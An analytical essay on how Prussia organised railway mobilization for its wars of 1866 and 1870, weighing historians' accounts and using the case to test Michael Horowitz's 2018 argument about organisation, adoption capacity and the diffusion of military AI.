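# Prussian railway mobilization as an analogy for military AI

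## What did railways change for an army, and how did Prussia organise to use them?

Prussia called up its army and carried it to the frontier by train before its wars with Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and won both. Writers on military artificial intelligence (AI) cite the case to argue that organising to use a technology matters more than possessing it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz discussed it in a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power.

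Germany was still a loose confederation of some 39 German-speaking states. Prussia, with its capital at Berlin, competed to lead it with the Austrian Empire, which the Habsburg dynasty ruled from Vienna. Austria looked much stronger. Wagner, an American officer, put its population at 35 million and Prussia's at under 20 million in *The Campaign of Königgrätz* (1889). Showalter's *The Prusso-German RMA, 1840–1871* (2015; RMA stands for "revolution in military affairs") counts Austria and France, which lay to the west, as the defining military powers of mid-century Europe.

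From 1857, Helmuth von Moltke led the Prussian General Staff, the body of trained officers that planned mobilization and campaigns. He knew railways as a businessman as well as a soldier. *Prussian Absorption of U.S. Lessons in the Military Uses of Railroads* (Kelley, 2022), a US Army thesis, reports that he joined the board of the Berlin-Hamburg line in 1841, risked his savings on it, and published a guide to choosing railway routes in 1843.

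### Three jobs for a railway in war

Mobilization means calling up reservists, equipping them and bringing units to war strength. Trains take the reservists to their depots. Concentration means moving the mobilized units to the area from which the campaign starts. Supply means providing for men, horses and guns once the army has marched off. Trains carry supplies as far as the railhead, the last station the army can use, and wagons carry them from there.

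Mobilization and concentration happen once, at home, on undamaged track, so a staff can schedule every train in advance. Supply continues throughout the war, often over lines that a retreating enemy has wrecked, and nobody can know beforehand where the army will be when its food arrives.

Troops who travelled by rail arrived much sooner than troops who marched, in fuller numbers and less tired. In 1851 Austria moved a division of 14,500 men, 48 guns, 464 vehicles and almost 2,000 horses 187 miles by rail in two days. A big column with its baggage marched about twelve miles a day, so the same journey by road would have taken more than two weeks. Pratt (1915), who gives this example in *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest*, puts as much weight on the men's condition on arrival. He quotes a British engineer officer's estimate that a force of 50,000 marching a hundred miles in ten days,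 in good weather and without seeing an enemy, would lose 2,000 to 2,500 men. Rain or a sharp fight increased the losses.

Railways made an even greater difference to supply, because draught animals eat part of the load they pull. Kelley describes an American Civil War wagon that six mules pulled at fifteen miles a day. It carried two tons, half of it fodder, and had a range of about 300 miles. If that range has to include the return trip, the wagon can supply an army at most 150 miles away. The Union general William Sherman, whom Pratt quotes, put the practical limit at 100 miles. A freight locomotive of the period pulled up to 150 tons at five times the wagon's speed.

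### How many days a railway needs

An army corps of 30,000 men was too large for one train, which in the early decades cancelled most of the gain in speed. A Berlin pamphlet of 1836 concluded that troops would arrive sooner on foot. In the winter of 1850 Austria took 26 days to move 75,000 men about 150 miles by rail, and Pratt reports that they could have marched the distance in the same time. He blames single track, too few staff and carriages, bad weather and a lack of preparation. Kelley, however, says Austria's rail movement that year went smoothly enough to convince the Prussian General Staff that moving troops by rail could work.

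What counts is how many trains the lines can pass in a day:

days needed = trains required ÷ (number of lines × trains per line per day)

According to Pratt, the German armies ran 1,200 trains to the French frontier over nine lines in the eleven days from 24 July to 3 August 1870, carrying 350,000 men, 87,000 horses and 8,400 guns and vehicles. That is about twelve trains per line per day. At that rate, the same movement over three lines would have taken 33 days.

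Double track raises the last term in the formula. On a single track, returning empty trains share the rails with full ones going out, and each has to wait for the other at a passing place. With a second track, as HistoryNet notes, trains can run to and from the frontier at the same time. German planners before 1914 allowed for a train every 20 minutes on double track and every 40 on single track. Halving the 1870 rate from twelve trains a day to six would turn the eleven days into 22.

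By this measure France had the better network. According to a Prussian officer's pamphlet of 1868, cited on the history site Weapons and Warfare, only a quarter of Prussian lines had double track, compared with more than two thirds of French lines. (HistoryNet puts the French share at four fifths.) France also had more rolling stock than the North German states, faster trains and larger loading facilities, but in Showalter's account it lacked a concept for using them. The formula gives only the best case, because it leaves out the last train's travel time and assumes that someone at the destination clears the platforms as fast as trains arrive.

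### Moltke's memorandum of 2 April 1866

Ten weeks before the war with Austria, Moltke made this kind of calculation for both sides in his *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria*. The likely battleground was Bohemia, the Austrian province that is now the western half of the Czech Republic, and neighbouring Saxony. Prussia had five railway lines to that border and could have its army essentially concentrated there in 25 days. Austria had one line into Bohemia and would need 45 days to assemble 200,000 men. If Bavaria, the largest south German state, opened its line from Regensburg to Prague to Austrian troops, Austria would save about 15 days.

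Moltke then worked out how many men each side could have in the theatre on day 31. The Prussian total below combines his two groups, of over 100,000 men at Dresden and over 150,000 facing Bohemia.

| | Prussia | Austria and Saxony, without the Bavarian line | Austria and Saxony, with the Bavarian line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway lines | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Days to concentrate | 25 | 45 | about 30 |
| Men on day 31 | over 250,000 | at most 174,000 | 240,000 |

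The Bavarian line was therefore worth about 66,000 men to Austria on that date. Bavaria's own army numbered about 40,000, and Moltke doubted that it would be ready before the first battle. He concluded that Prussia should worry much more about the railway than about the soldiers.

Moltke's memorandum gave Prussia 25 days to assemble 250,000 men and Austria 45 days to assemble its army, although Prussia had five railway lines to Austria's one. Preparation time may explain why Prussia's lead was not larger. Using a Bavarian line as well would save Austria 15 days. If that line could carry as much as the Austrian one, it would halve the transport time, which means transport took 30 of the 45 days. More track could not shorten the other 15 days, which were presumably spent calling up and equipping the men. With the same 15 days of preparation, Prussia would need about 22 or 23 days over five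 lines, close to Moltke's 25. This split is inferred from his figures, but it shows that an army could save time in two separate ways, by getting more trains through or by getting the men ready sooner.

Speed could make up for Prussia's smaller numbers because Austria needed time to assemble its army. Austria could raise more men in the end, and Wagner puts its full strength with reserves at 700,000, but a regiment still in Hungary on day 31 could not fight in Bohemia that day. Moltke wanted to strike the first blows while the Austrian army was incomplete, and he held that the outcome depended on when each side could use its troops as well as on how many it had. The advantage would not last, because Austria would have its 200,000 men in place by day 45. Moltke therefore also used the memorandum to urge his government to act, telling it that success depended on deciding for war earlier than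 Vienna did, "if possible, right now".

Moltke did not get the early start he wanted. Austria began to mobilize three weeks before Prussia by Kelley's dates, and ten weeks before by Wagner's. Prussia still caught up, because its railways carried 197,000 men, 55,000 horses and 5,300 wagons to the assembly areas in the 21 days from 16 May to 5 June. The five lines ended at points spread along 300 miles of border, so the army arrived in separate groups that had to unite further forward. Showalter remarks that the layout of the track shaped Moltke's offensive plans as much as strategic principle did.

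### What Prussia built

In 1850, during a crisis with Austria, Prussia called up about half a million men and sent them to the border by rail without detailed arrangements. Kelley recounts that units lost their equipment, troops and stores piled up at the railheads, and battalions reached their assembly areas to find nothing to eat.

Prussia fixed much of its mobilization through local recruitment and the telegraph rather than the railways. Each army corps except the Guards belonged to a province, and each brigade, regiment and battalion to a smaller district from which it drew its recruits in peace and war. A reservist therefore lived near his unit and knew where to report. Austria feared revolts among its many peoples, so it kept regiments away from their home provinces, where soldiers would have no ties to the people they might have to suppress. Its reservists had to cross the empire to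 join their regiments. In Prussia, sending orders by telegraph cut the time needed to notify units from five days to one. Wagner writes that Prussia completed its 1866 mobilization in fourteen days.

The army began rehearsing with trains in 1859. Soldiers practised loading and unloading boxcars, and that summer V Corps completed a trial mobilization in Posen, an eastern province with poor communications, in 29 days. Planners reserved each train for one complete battalion, squadron or battery from its first station to its last, which dealt with the worst confusion of 1850. The war ministry required carriages to have removable benches and freight cars to have removable partitions.

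In 1864 Moltke set up a railway section within the General Staff, under Major Hermann von Wartensleben, to draw up movement plans and timetables. According to Pratt, officers doing such work need to know the gradients, the number of locomotives and wagons, the length of the platforms, the sidings and the water supply for every line. From these they calculate how many vehicles a unit fills, how long it takes to board, and how closely one train can follow another. They then stagger the arrivals so that trains from different towns do not reach the same station at once. The section was first tested within the year, in a war against Denmark, when troops took six days to make journeys that would have taken sixteen by road.

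Railway companies, many of them private, owned the trains and employed the people who could run them. In 1866 Prussia therefore put the army's whole movement by rail under an Executive Commission of two men in Berlin, Wartensleben for the General Staff and an official of the ministry responsible for railways. Wartensleben made sure military trains had priority, while the official stopped the army from demanding what was technically impossible. Line commissions, each pairing an officer with a railwayman, did the same for individual routes.

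After the war a committee of staff officers and railway officials investigated what had gone wrong, chiefly with supplies, and its scheme became a regulation on 2 May 1867. Prussia kept it secret until 1870. The regulation added a Central Commission, with members from the General Staff and the ministries of war, commerce and the interior, to prepare plans in peacetime. In wartime the line commissions would settle timetables, routes and the stations where troops stopped for coffee. They had authority across company and state borders, which mattered in a country with about fifty railway companies and nine ministries of commerce. According to Weapons and Warfare, a white lamp meant "stop" on some stretches of the network and "all clear" on others.

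According to Showalter, the army of the new, Prussian-dominated North German Confederation still needed more than a month to concentrate against France in 1867. By 1870, constant revision of the movement plan had cut this to twenty days. However, Pratt found a weak point in the 1867 scheme, which made rail transport only one of many responsibilities of an inspector-general who also handled supply, roads, telegraphs, post, hospitals, remounts and prisoners of war.

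### France in 1859 and the American Civil War

France used railways on this scale before Prussia did. When it went to war with Austria in northern Italy in 1859, its lines carried 604,000 men and 129,000 horses in 86 days. Nearly 76,000 men left Paris for the Mediterranean and the Italian frontier in ten days in April, a journey that would have taken sixty days by road. But food supplies did not keep up with the troops. Pratt writes that on the day after the French beat the Austrians in June, the troops had only biscuit too mouldy to eat, and they could not pursue.

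The Union, the northern side in the American Civil War of 1861–65, went furthest in using railways for supply. Its government took over 2,105 miles of line during the war and put a railway manager, Daniel McCallum, in charge, with a Construction Corps to rebuild what the enemy tore up. During Sherman's 120-day advance on Atlanta in 1864, Confederate attacks stopped the trains for 20 days in all, and never for more than four days at a time.

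Prussian officers studied the American Civil War, and its example encouraged Moltke to create the railway section. McCallum's published report reached him in the spring of 1866. But Kelley argues that Prussia absorbed only some of the lessons, because the report came just before the war with Austria, distances in central Europe were shorter, and many Prussian officers thought of supply as clerks' work. Captain Justus Scheibert, whom the General Staff had sent to observe the American war, admired the Confederates for having so few supplies, since an army without stores moved more freely. In May 1866 Moltke gave each of his three field armies a railway detachment on the American model. Each detachment had little more than 100 men, compared with 777 in the American construction corps, and four horse-drawn wagons for tools and materials the men could not carry.

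## How much did railways decide the wars of 1866 and 1870?

Railways largely determined how soon each army could start fighting. They had much less effect on how the armies fought or were fed afterwards. Historians who disagree about the importance of railways are often describing different stages of the same war.

### 1866: five lines, three armies

Five railway lines carried the Prussian army to the border, ending at Halle, Torgau, Görlitz, Freyburg and Neisse. According to Kelley, eight trains a day on each line could deliver a corps in two weeks. Moltke formed his armies based on where the men had got off the trains. The Army of the Elbe, with 46,000 men, was in the west around Halle and Torgau. The First Army had 93,000 in the centre at Görlitz, and the Second Army had 115,000 in the east around Freyburg and Neisse.

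This was dangerous because an enemy who had assembled sooner could have thrown his whole strength at one army before the others came to help. Moltke wanted the three to meet near Gitschin, about 30 miles inside Bohemia, and ordered the advance on 23 June. The railways had scattered the Prussians, but the Austrians concentrated too slowly to take advantage. They could not gather enough troops near the border to stop any of the three armies, and instead fought a series of separate delaying actions in which they lost 30,000 men.

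By the main battle, near the town of Königgrätz on 3 July, Prussia no longer had the lead in numbers that Moltke's April memorandum had forecast. Kelley puts the Austrian army at 240,000, while Weapons and Warfare gives each side about 220,000. By Kelley's dates, Austria had begun concentrating its army 73 days earlier, which was ample time even with one railway line. Prussia still had the initiative from its fast start. It was fighting on Austrian soil, against an army that had already lost a string of battles.

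The three armies came together on foot, without using trains. The telegraph stopped working for them once they entered Bohemia, so Moltke and his commanders relied on mounted couriers. When Moltke reached Gitschin on 30 June, he found that all three armies had lost touch with the main Austrian force. When the First Army and the Army of the Elbe attacked on the morning of 3 July, the Second Army was still some twenty miles away, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. It arrived from the north later that day and attacked the right flank of the Austrians, who were facing west, and their line gave way.

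The wide spacing of the railheads thus ended in a flank attack. EBSCO describes a deliberate plan to surround the Austrians. Kelley gives more weight to accident, because fighting at the border and poor communications had delayed the Second Army.

### The needle gun and the Austrian generals

Until the Second Army arrived, the other two Prussian armies had to hold on against superior numbers. Their infantry carried the Dreyse needle gun, a breech-loading rifle. A soldier could load it lying down and fire up to five shots a minute, about four times the rate of the muzzle-loaders that most European armies used. Austria lost 24,000 men in the battle and Prussia 9,000.

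Weapons and Warfare argues that one Prussian division could never have held a vital wood, the Swiepwald, without its rifle, the needle gun. It also quotes Friedrich Engels, who wrote on military affairs and doubted that the two Prussian armies could have joined up without the needle gun. If Engels was right, the railway deployment depended on the rifle. Moltke could risk scattering his armies because small Prussian units could beat off larger Austrian ones.

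Austria's tactics, as well as the Prussian rifle, must account for part of its losses. Bennett (2022), in *International analysis of battlefield performance in the Austro-Prussian War, 1866–1870*, describes a clash between two tactical systems. Prussian infantry manoeuvred in small company columns and spread out before contact. The Austrians charged in big battalion columns, hoping to cross the dangerous ground quickly and fight hand to hand, but these columns were ideal targets for the needle gun. Bavaria and Hanover, which fought on Austria's side and faced the same weapon, used more defensive linear tactics and generally suffered less humiliating defeats.

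Artillery explains little of the Prussian success in 1866. Prussia had modern steel breech-loading guns, but Bennett says outdated doctrine limited their role, and the First Army never found firing positions for 80 of its guns at Königgrätz, more than a quarter of the total.

The Austrian commander, Ludwig von Benedek, also made his enemy's task easier. He fortified a line of hills and counted on the Prussians to attack it head-on, where his gunners had already measured the ranges. Moltke later said that nobody had dreamed the Austrians would expose themselves as they did. Battlefield Anomalies' *The Battle of Königgrätz Revisited* holds that better and more aggressive Austrian generals could have changed the whole war early on, when the Prussian armies were furthest apart.

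### Supply in Bohemia

Prussia's supply system broke down almost as soon as the troops left the railheads. The General Staff had planned on one road for each corps, but only two main roads ran in the direction of the advance, and Moltke gave fighting troops priority on them. Each corps had 292 men to load its wagons and bring up its supplies, but nobody was assigned to unload the trains. When Moltke moved his headquarters into Bohemia, he took Wartensleben with him, so the Executive Commission in Berlin lost the one officer who understood the whole system.

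Contractors kept sending goods and the railway companies kept forwarding them. Berlin bakers made bread for the First Army that piled up and rotted at the border. By the end of the seven-week campaign, some 18,000 tons of provisions had gone to waste in railway wagons. Kelley takes much of this from Martin van Creveld's *When demigods rode rails* (2023), a chapter of *Supplying War*, which first came out in 1977.

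Hunger may have kept Prussia from a more complete victory. The writer William Welsh says that Prussian soldiers were already short of food and sleep on the morning of Königgrätz, and Wagner noted that many fought the whole day without eating. At 6.30 that evening Moltke ordered a day of rest, and the beaten Austrians got away. Kelley suggests hunger was one reason, along with the thousands of wounded still lying on the field.

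Kelley also thinks the Prussians could have run out of ammunition if Austria had fought on. That seems doubtful for the infantry, who by Kelley's own figures fired an average of seven cartridges each in the whole campaign.

Pratt thinks better of the small railway detachments. When the Austrians blasted rock onto the track in a deep cutting, seventy men cleared it before midnight the same day. From 18 to 27 July the Prussians could use the line through Prague to Brünn, because an Austrian officer had hesitated to blow up a bridge over the Elbe. Pratt cites an estimate that even a temporary replacement would have taken six weeks to build. But Prussia had won the decisive battle two weeks before the line became available.

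### 1870: why the better network did not help France

Only half a dozen big companies ran the French network, which also had the advantage over the German one in double track and rolling stock. French soldiers were fed on board, while German trains had to stop for meals, according to HistoryNet. Van Creveld, quoted in Weapons and Warfare, judged the French railways better in almost every respect.

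France also needed speed more than the Germans did. Its leaders knew the Germans could raise more men, and hoped to invade before the German armies were ready.

The French railway companies moved troops quickly. The first troop train left Paris at 5.45 p.m. on 16 July 1870, within a day of the government's order, and by 26 July the companies had sent off 186,620 men in 594 trains. Weapons and Warfare reports that 86,000 men had reached the border after ten days, with hardly any Germans facing them. The difference may be due to a misprint or to men still on the way, but on either figure France reached the frontier first.

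Many of these men did not belong to units that could fight. Germany brought its units up to strength at home and then moved them, while France tried to do both at once. French regiments reached the stations at peacetime strength, and some were three times the size of others, so some trains left nearly empty and others left men behind. The French also had to put corps together from scattered staffs and divisions, whereas Prussia's provincial corps already existed. On 21 July a French general telegraphed from Belfort that he could find neither his brigade nor his divisional commander, and did not know where his regiments were. In August, 4,000 to 5,000 stray soldiers at Reims wanted to plunder the supply wagons, and guards had to protect the station.

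Conditions were worst at Metz, the fortress city near the border where much of the French army was gathering. With good organisation, its station could unload 930 wagons in 24 hours. But supply officers refused to unload, saying they had no orders or did not know whether the troops would stay. The army then asked for forty trains to move a corps. The railwaymen had them ready within four hours, but the army cancelled the order, repeated it and cancelled it again. The chief supply officer was asking Paris for a million rations, although some were quite possibly already in the sidings. The Germans eventually captured 16,000 French railway wagons at Metz and elsewhere.

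France had nearly fixed these faults. In March 1869 the war minister, Marshal Adolphe Niel, set up a commission of soldiers, officials and railwaymen. It met 29 times and drafted a scheme much like the German one. Niel died before the government adopted it, and France went to war under transport rules from 1851 and 1855.

In the nineteen days to 4 August, the French railway companies moved 300,000 men, or about 16,000 a day. The German trains carried about 32,000 a day, on what was probably the weaker network. The comparison somewhat favors the Germans, because they had spent nine days mobilizing first and had complete units waiting for the trains. But that readiness was the advantage of mobilizing troops before moving them. By 3 August the Germans had 380,000 men in three armies near Trier, Kaiserslautern and Landau, and another 95,000 in reserve. Captain Luard, who wrote about the war four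 years later, counted fifteen complete corps on the frontier within a fortnight.

German trains did not always keep to the timetable. On one route Pratt describes, the first train took the planned forty hours and the next took ninety.

### Beyond the railheads in France

Moltke achieved this speed partly by sending each corps's fighting troops first and its wagons and supply staff last. Troops therefore ran short of food while they were still in Germany, and their commanders had to requisition food and carts from the local population. When they complained, Moltke refused to alter the timetable.

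The fighting began on 4 August. Within a month the Germans had trapped one French army in Metz and captured the other, along with Emperor Napoleon III, at Sedan. Many of the battles took place within 40 miles of the border, so the Germans won them before supply became a serious problem.

As the German armies marched further into France in 1870, their road wagons fell behind and the trains jammed. On 5 September, five railway lines held 2,322 standing wagons loaded with 16,830 tons of provisions for the Second Army, enough for 26 days. The First Army had started with 2,000 road vehicles and had twenty left by 17 October.

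The armies fed themselves by taking food from the surrounding country. They had arrived at harvest time in one of Europe's richest farming regions, and they captured French stores as well. On its 200-mile march from Metz to the river Loing, south of Paris, the Second Army consumed 6,500 tons of food and fodder. The districts it crossed held about 100,000 tons of flour alone.

The army also did not need many trainloads of ammunition. Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld’s “Supplying War”* gives van Creveld's figures for ammunition used in the whole war, 56 rifle rounds per infantryman and 199 shells per gun, and repeats his view that the army had set out with more than that. This is true of the rifle rounds, but Kelley puts the initial stock of shells at 157 per gun, which suggests that the artillery needed some resupply.

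Living off the land worked only while the army kept moving. From September some 200,000 German soldiers surrounded Paris, where the defenders had stripped the countryside of crops and livestock. French fortresses, notably Toul, blocked the railways behind the German army until late that month. French engineers had blown up a tunnel at Nanteuil, and the Germans tried to clear it, failed, and built a line around it. Trains could not reach the siege lines until late November. Meanwhile, Moltke had thousands of soldiers gather the harvest and turn it into rations. He had ordered up heavy guns on 9 September, but they did not open fire on the city until 5 January 1871. The armistice took effect on 28 January.

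A more favourable account, also on Weapons and Warfare, says captured French lines sustained both the siege and operations elsewhere. Pratt's evidence supports this only for the last part of the war. He says trains from Germany met barely half the needs of the troops around Paris, and that supply became fairly regular only at the end of 1870. By then the Germans held 2,500 miles of French railway and had brought in 3,500 of their own railwaymen to run it.

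### Numbers and guns in 1870

Germany's numerical advantage clearly mattered. When Napoleon III took command at Metz on 28 July, his main army had about 200,000 men, little more than half the number Moltke had on the frontier six days later. But the railways helped to produce this advantage. Michael Howard points out in his 1961 history *The Franco-Prussian War* that men who travelled by train arrived fit, so an army could include reservists straight from civilian life as well as hardened regulars.

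By 1870 the needle gun no longer gave Prussia an advantage, since France had its own breech-loader, the Chassepot. Bennett reports that when the two rifles were demonstrated in London before the war, critics called the needle gun clumsy. Prussia's artillery, however, had improved. The army now had an excellent doctrine for its steel guns, many of them made by Krupp, and it used them so well in 1870 that rifled breech-loading artillery became the model for other armies. Artillery is therefore a much more plausible explanation for the battles of 1870 than for those of 1866.

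### Where the historians conflict

Pratt's and van Creveld's accounts mostly fit together, though Pratt stresses what armies gained from rail and van Creveld how little they depended on it. Pratt says that rail movements in 1866 took a third of the time they would have taken by road, and that this speed gave Prussia a great advantage. He also dismisses the supposed perfection of German rail transport in 1870 as a fiction. Van Creveld accepts that the German mobilization ran as if someone had pushed a button, but argues that rail played a small part after the troops got off the trains. In his view, armies became tied to their railways only by 1914, when they needed a constant flow of shells and spare parts.

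Howard and van Creveld disagree about supply. Howard counts easier supply of large forces among the benefits of railways. Railways could provide this, as the Union army had shown in the American Civil War, but the provisions that rotted in 1866 and 1870 support van Creveld.

Howard mainly blames the French defeat on a broader problem, a faulty military system that had failed to keep up with fifty years of social and economic change. Showalter makes a narrower version of the same argument, that France had the better equipment but no concept for using it. The chaos at Metz supports both arguments.

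*The Moltke Myth* (Zuber, 2008) is mainly about the legend of Moltke as a nearly infallible commander. Zuber attributes Prussia's victories to training, weapons and doctrine instead of one man's genius. Much of this is compatible with an important role for railways, because mobilizing by rail relied on a staff section, a committee and several years of rehearsal. Niel had reached similar ideas in France.

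Zuber's emphasis conflicts with the suggestion on Weapons and Warfare that Germany arguably won the war of 1870 before anyone fired a shot. But the same Weapons and Warfare account contains good evidence against that suggestion. German planners expected to fight around the border and had even prepared to give up much of the Rhineland, so they evidently did not think a fast concentration had decided the war.

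The evidence best supports the view that in 1866 railways let Prussia attack first and survive the separation of its armies, while the needle gun, Austrian shock tactics and Benedek's exposed flank decided the battle of Königgrätz. Without Prussia's five railway lines, Austria's earlier start in mobilizing might have put the Prussians on the defensive.

Railway organisation mattered more in 1870 than in 1866. France's plan depended on assembling its army faster than Germany, but it was slower despite having better track, so the difference lay in how well each side had prepared its units, timetables and orders. As a result, Germany had a large, complete army at the border facing a smaller, disordered French one. German artillery and French mistakes then helped turn that advantage into the victories of August and September, in which supply trains played little part.

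## What does Horowitz's 2018 article take from the railways?

France had better track than Prussia in 1870 and still lost the war. Michael Horowitz, who studies how armies adopt new methods, applied research on such cases to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had said in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Horowitz asked whether a lead in technology brings power, and how long it lasts. He considered only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as recognising objects in images.

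### An enabler, not a weapon

Horowitz sorts technologies by what people use them for. The telegraph connects people at a distance, and missiles and bullets do damage. Railways are a transport technology, "as is a bicycle". Electricity has no single purpose and improves many other technologies, so he calls it an enabling technology. He puts AI in the same group and also compares it to the internal combustion engine. AI can steer a vehicle, sort information or help direct a battle. Much the same image-recognition methods tag holiday photographs and pick out objects in drone video for Project Maven, a US military programme.

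So Horowitz does not liken AI to the railway. He uses the railway to show how armies adopt a technology and how it spreads.

He also distinguishes a new technology from a military innovation, which he defines as a significant change in how a military organises and fights. His main example is the aircraft carrier. Britain invented it in 1918 but used its planes mainly as spotters for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies used it as a floating airfield and transformed naval war. Mass conscription in revolutionary France was an innovation that needed no new machine. By this definition, Prussia's innovation was its timetables, railway section and line commissions. In 2018, Horowitz thought no army had yet used AI in a way that met the definition.

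### Adoption capacity theory

Horowitz set out his adoption capacity theory in a 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He argues that the money and organisational change needed to adopt an innovation determine how fast it spreads and who gains from it. The money goes mainly on hardware. The organisational change is hard if the innovation alters what a military sees as its main task, or threatens the standing of the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force. High prices favour rich states, but the need to reorganise can hurt them, because an army that already thinks itself the best sees little reason to change.

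To apply the theory to AI, Horowitz asks how the technology might change fighting, who will be able to reorganise to use it, and how it will spread. His example for the first question is the machine gun, which helped attackers when only one side had it but helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War when both did.

Horowitz discusses railways under the other two headings. On reorganising, he writes that every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time. The Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them to project power quickly, and other armies then adapted. On spread, he writes that commercial demand for fast shipping sped up the building of dense railway networks around the world, which made it difficult for any country to keep a lead in railways. He gives each point three sentences, and mentions railways elsewhere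 only in the bicycle remark and briefly in his conclusion.

### Two scenarios for AI

Horowitz thinks how long any lead in military AI lasts will depend largely on whether armies can build on commercial products. He sets out two scenarios and does not choose between them.

| | Built on commercial AI | Built on military-only research |
|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Image recognition | Software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed |
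| How rivals catch up | They buy it, copy it or develop it themselves, with help from published code | They steal it or imitate what they can observe |
| Who can compete | Many countries, perhaps including Singapore, Germany and Brazil | Mainly the United States, China and Russia |
| First-mover advantage | Short | Potentially large |

Training an advanced AI system takes expensive hardware, and if only a few companies or states can afford it, the technology will spread slowly. But a finished system is software that needs far less computing power to run, which makes it easier to pass on.

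The railway case supports the commercial scenario, at least for track and rolling stock. But companies didn't need a plan for sending a whole army to the French border, and Prussia kept its 1867 transport regulation secret. Prussia's advantage in 1870 came from this military planning, which commerce did not supply. Horowitz's two lessons fit together because when every power can get the hardware, they compete over how to use it. He makes the same argument about 1940, when Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had a new way of fighting with them.

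Secrecy probably did little to protect the Prussian lead, since Marshal Niel's commission had drafted a similar scheme for France before the war.

### Was Prussia first to combine them?

France in 1859 and the Union in the American Civil War had already moved large armies by rail. According to *Cavalry to Computer*, an essay in The National Interest on military revolutions since the fourteenth century, both sides in the Civil War were quick to exploit the railway and the telegraph but took years to see that rifled weapons had made Napoleon's tactics obsolete. Prussia can therefore claim only to have been the first in Europe to use railways, the telegraph and rifled weapons well in one campaign. Horowitz's claim still holds because he is writing about Europe.

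Horowitz's premise that everyone had the same technology is weaker, because some of Prussia's advantage in 1866 was better equipment. Prussia had a faster-firing rifle than Austria and more railway lines to the border. The rifle was 25 years old by then, so Austria had had time to adopt something like it but had not.

The three technologies were mostly used one after another. The telegraph carried the call-up orders, trains took the men to the border, and the men fought with their rifles. The railway depended on the telegraph, because trains could not leave on schedule if the reservists had not received their orders. The rifle mattered to the railway plan because it protected the scattered armies. Showalter describes a fight at Podol on 26 June 1866 in which one Prussian company fired 5,700 rounds in 33 minutes. The Austrians lost 1,000 of the 3,000 men they sent in, and the Prussians lost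 130. At Nachod the next day, one Prussian corps inflicted over 5,600 casualties and suffered fewer than 1,200.

Prussia does not seem to have planned all of this. *War, Technology, and Industrial Change, 1850–1914* credits Moltke, with Bismarck's support, with a deliberate military-technological revolution, prompted by the danger of having stronger neighbours and no natural frontiers. That account fits the railway and the telegraph. But senior Prussian officers were still sending massed formations into frontal attacks in the manoeuvres of 1861, and they made the same mistakes two years later. They changed their tactics in the 1864 war against Denmark, where they watched their Austrian allies charge with the bayonet and decided to let the Danes attack instead.

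By 1870 the rifle was no longer part of Prussia's advantage, because the French had a better one. The Prussian Guard lost 30 per cent of its men advancing up an open hillside in columns at St Privat. Much of Prussia's advantage in battle came from its artillery instead. Showalter's book *Railroads and Rifles*, which Horowitz cites for his passage on Prussia, is about railways, breech-loading rifles and Krupp's cannon, not the telegraph.

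Neither war therefore fits all of Horowitz's account. The case that organisation matters more than possessing the technology rests mainly on 1870, and on the railway and the General Staff rather than on a set of three inventions.

### What reorganising cost

Horowitz's theory helps explain why Austria and France, the leading armies of the day, did not master railway mobilization before Prussia. In Showalter's account, Austria expected to win its wars on the battlefield and spent its money on fortresses and a bloated officer corps. The French army left logistics to bureaucrats. Prussia had a similar weakness in supply, which it reorganised much less thoroughly than mobilization and concentration, where Moltke needed speed.

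Reorganisation also caused a political crisis. Albrecht von Roon, who became war minister, wanted to call up over 60,000 conscripts a year instead of 40,000, for three years with the army and four in the reserve. The Landwehr, a militia led largely by part-time officers, would mostly provide garrisons. The army said it needed the third year to train men to fight in small groups with a breech-loader. When reorganisation began in 1860, parliament fought the crown for control of the new army and refused to pay for it. The crisis brought Bismarck to power in 1862, and the government carried on without parliament's consent. Few governments would have done this for a reform that raised the army's war strength only from 335,000 to 368,000.

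The Strategy Bridge's *The Roots of Modern Military Education* attributes Prussia's success in 1870 mostly to another kind of organisation, the schooling of officers. This agrees with Horowitz's view that equipment was not decisive, but it implies that the Prussian system is harder to copy, because educating a generation of staff officers takes much longer than drawing up a timetable.

### Did commerce even out the railways?

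Bogart (2009), in *Nationalizations and the Development of Transport Systems*, compared railway networks across countries between 1860 and 1912. He found that states nationalised more of their railways when their neighbours were militarily strong, and that nationalisation slowed the growth of the network. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, draw on his work and conclude that governments expecting war took control of railways and influenced where the lines ran but, with a few exceptions, did not build more track. This supports Horowitz's view that the military did not drive the growth of the networks.

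Commercial demand made a permanent lead in railways unlikely, but it left gaps between rivals that could matter in a war lasting seven weeks. Austria still had only one line into Bohemia in 1866, although railways had been spreading for decades. The French network was better suited to war than the Prussian one, partly because the French government had played a large part in building it, with strategy in mind.

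### How fast did other powers copy Prussia?

In his chapter on Prussia's military revolution, Showalter says that within 25 years every European great power except Britain had adopted the main technical and organisational features of the Prussian system, and Germany's special advantage was gone. The equipment spread fastest, and by the mid-1870s railways and modern rifles were central to every major continental army. Rivals also imitated the General Staff but didn't quite reproduce it.

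Conscription took longer than Showalter's 25 years in France and Italy, judged by the strict test that Onorato and colleagues use. They date it from when a great power made military service universal, with no exemption for property owners and no right to pay for a substitute. Austria met this test in 1868, two years after its defeat, and Russia in 1874. France abolished paid substitutes in 1872 but let certain groups avoid service until 1905. Italy met the test in 1907, and Britain, which relied on its navy, in 1916. Their table dates universal service in Prussia to 1813, though better-off Prussians still had many ways to avoid it.

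Armies adopted these changes in roughly the order that adoption capacity theory predicts. They took up rifles and railways quickly, but were slower to reorganise themselves or conscript the middle classes. Austria is an exception. It changed its conscription law almost at once, perhaps because losing a war had made a difficult reform much easier to accept.

Onorato and colleagues also give a reason to think Horowitz understates the importance of the technology. They studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and found that wartime armies were on average about two million men larger after 1859, the year they take as the start of large-scale military rail use. The two world wars account for much of that increase, and they do not treat the link between track and army size as conclusive proof that railways caused the growth. But they make a good case that railways pushed very different states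 towards the same kind of mass army, though organisation may explain which states built one first.

### A short lead with lasting results

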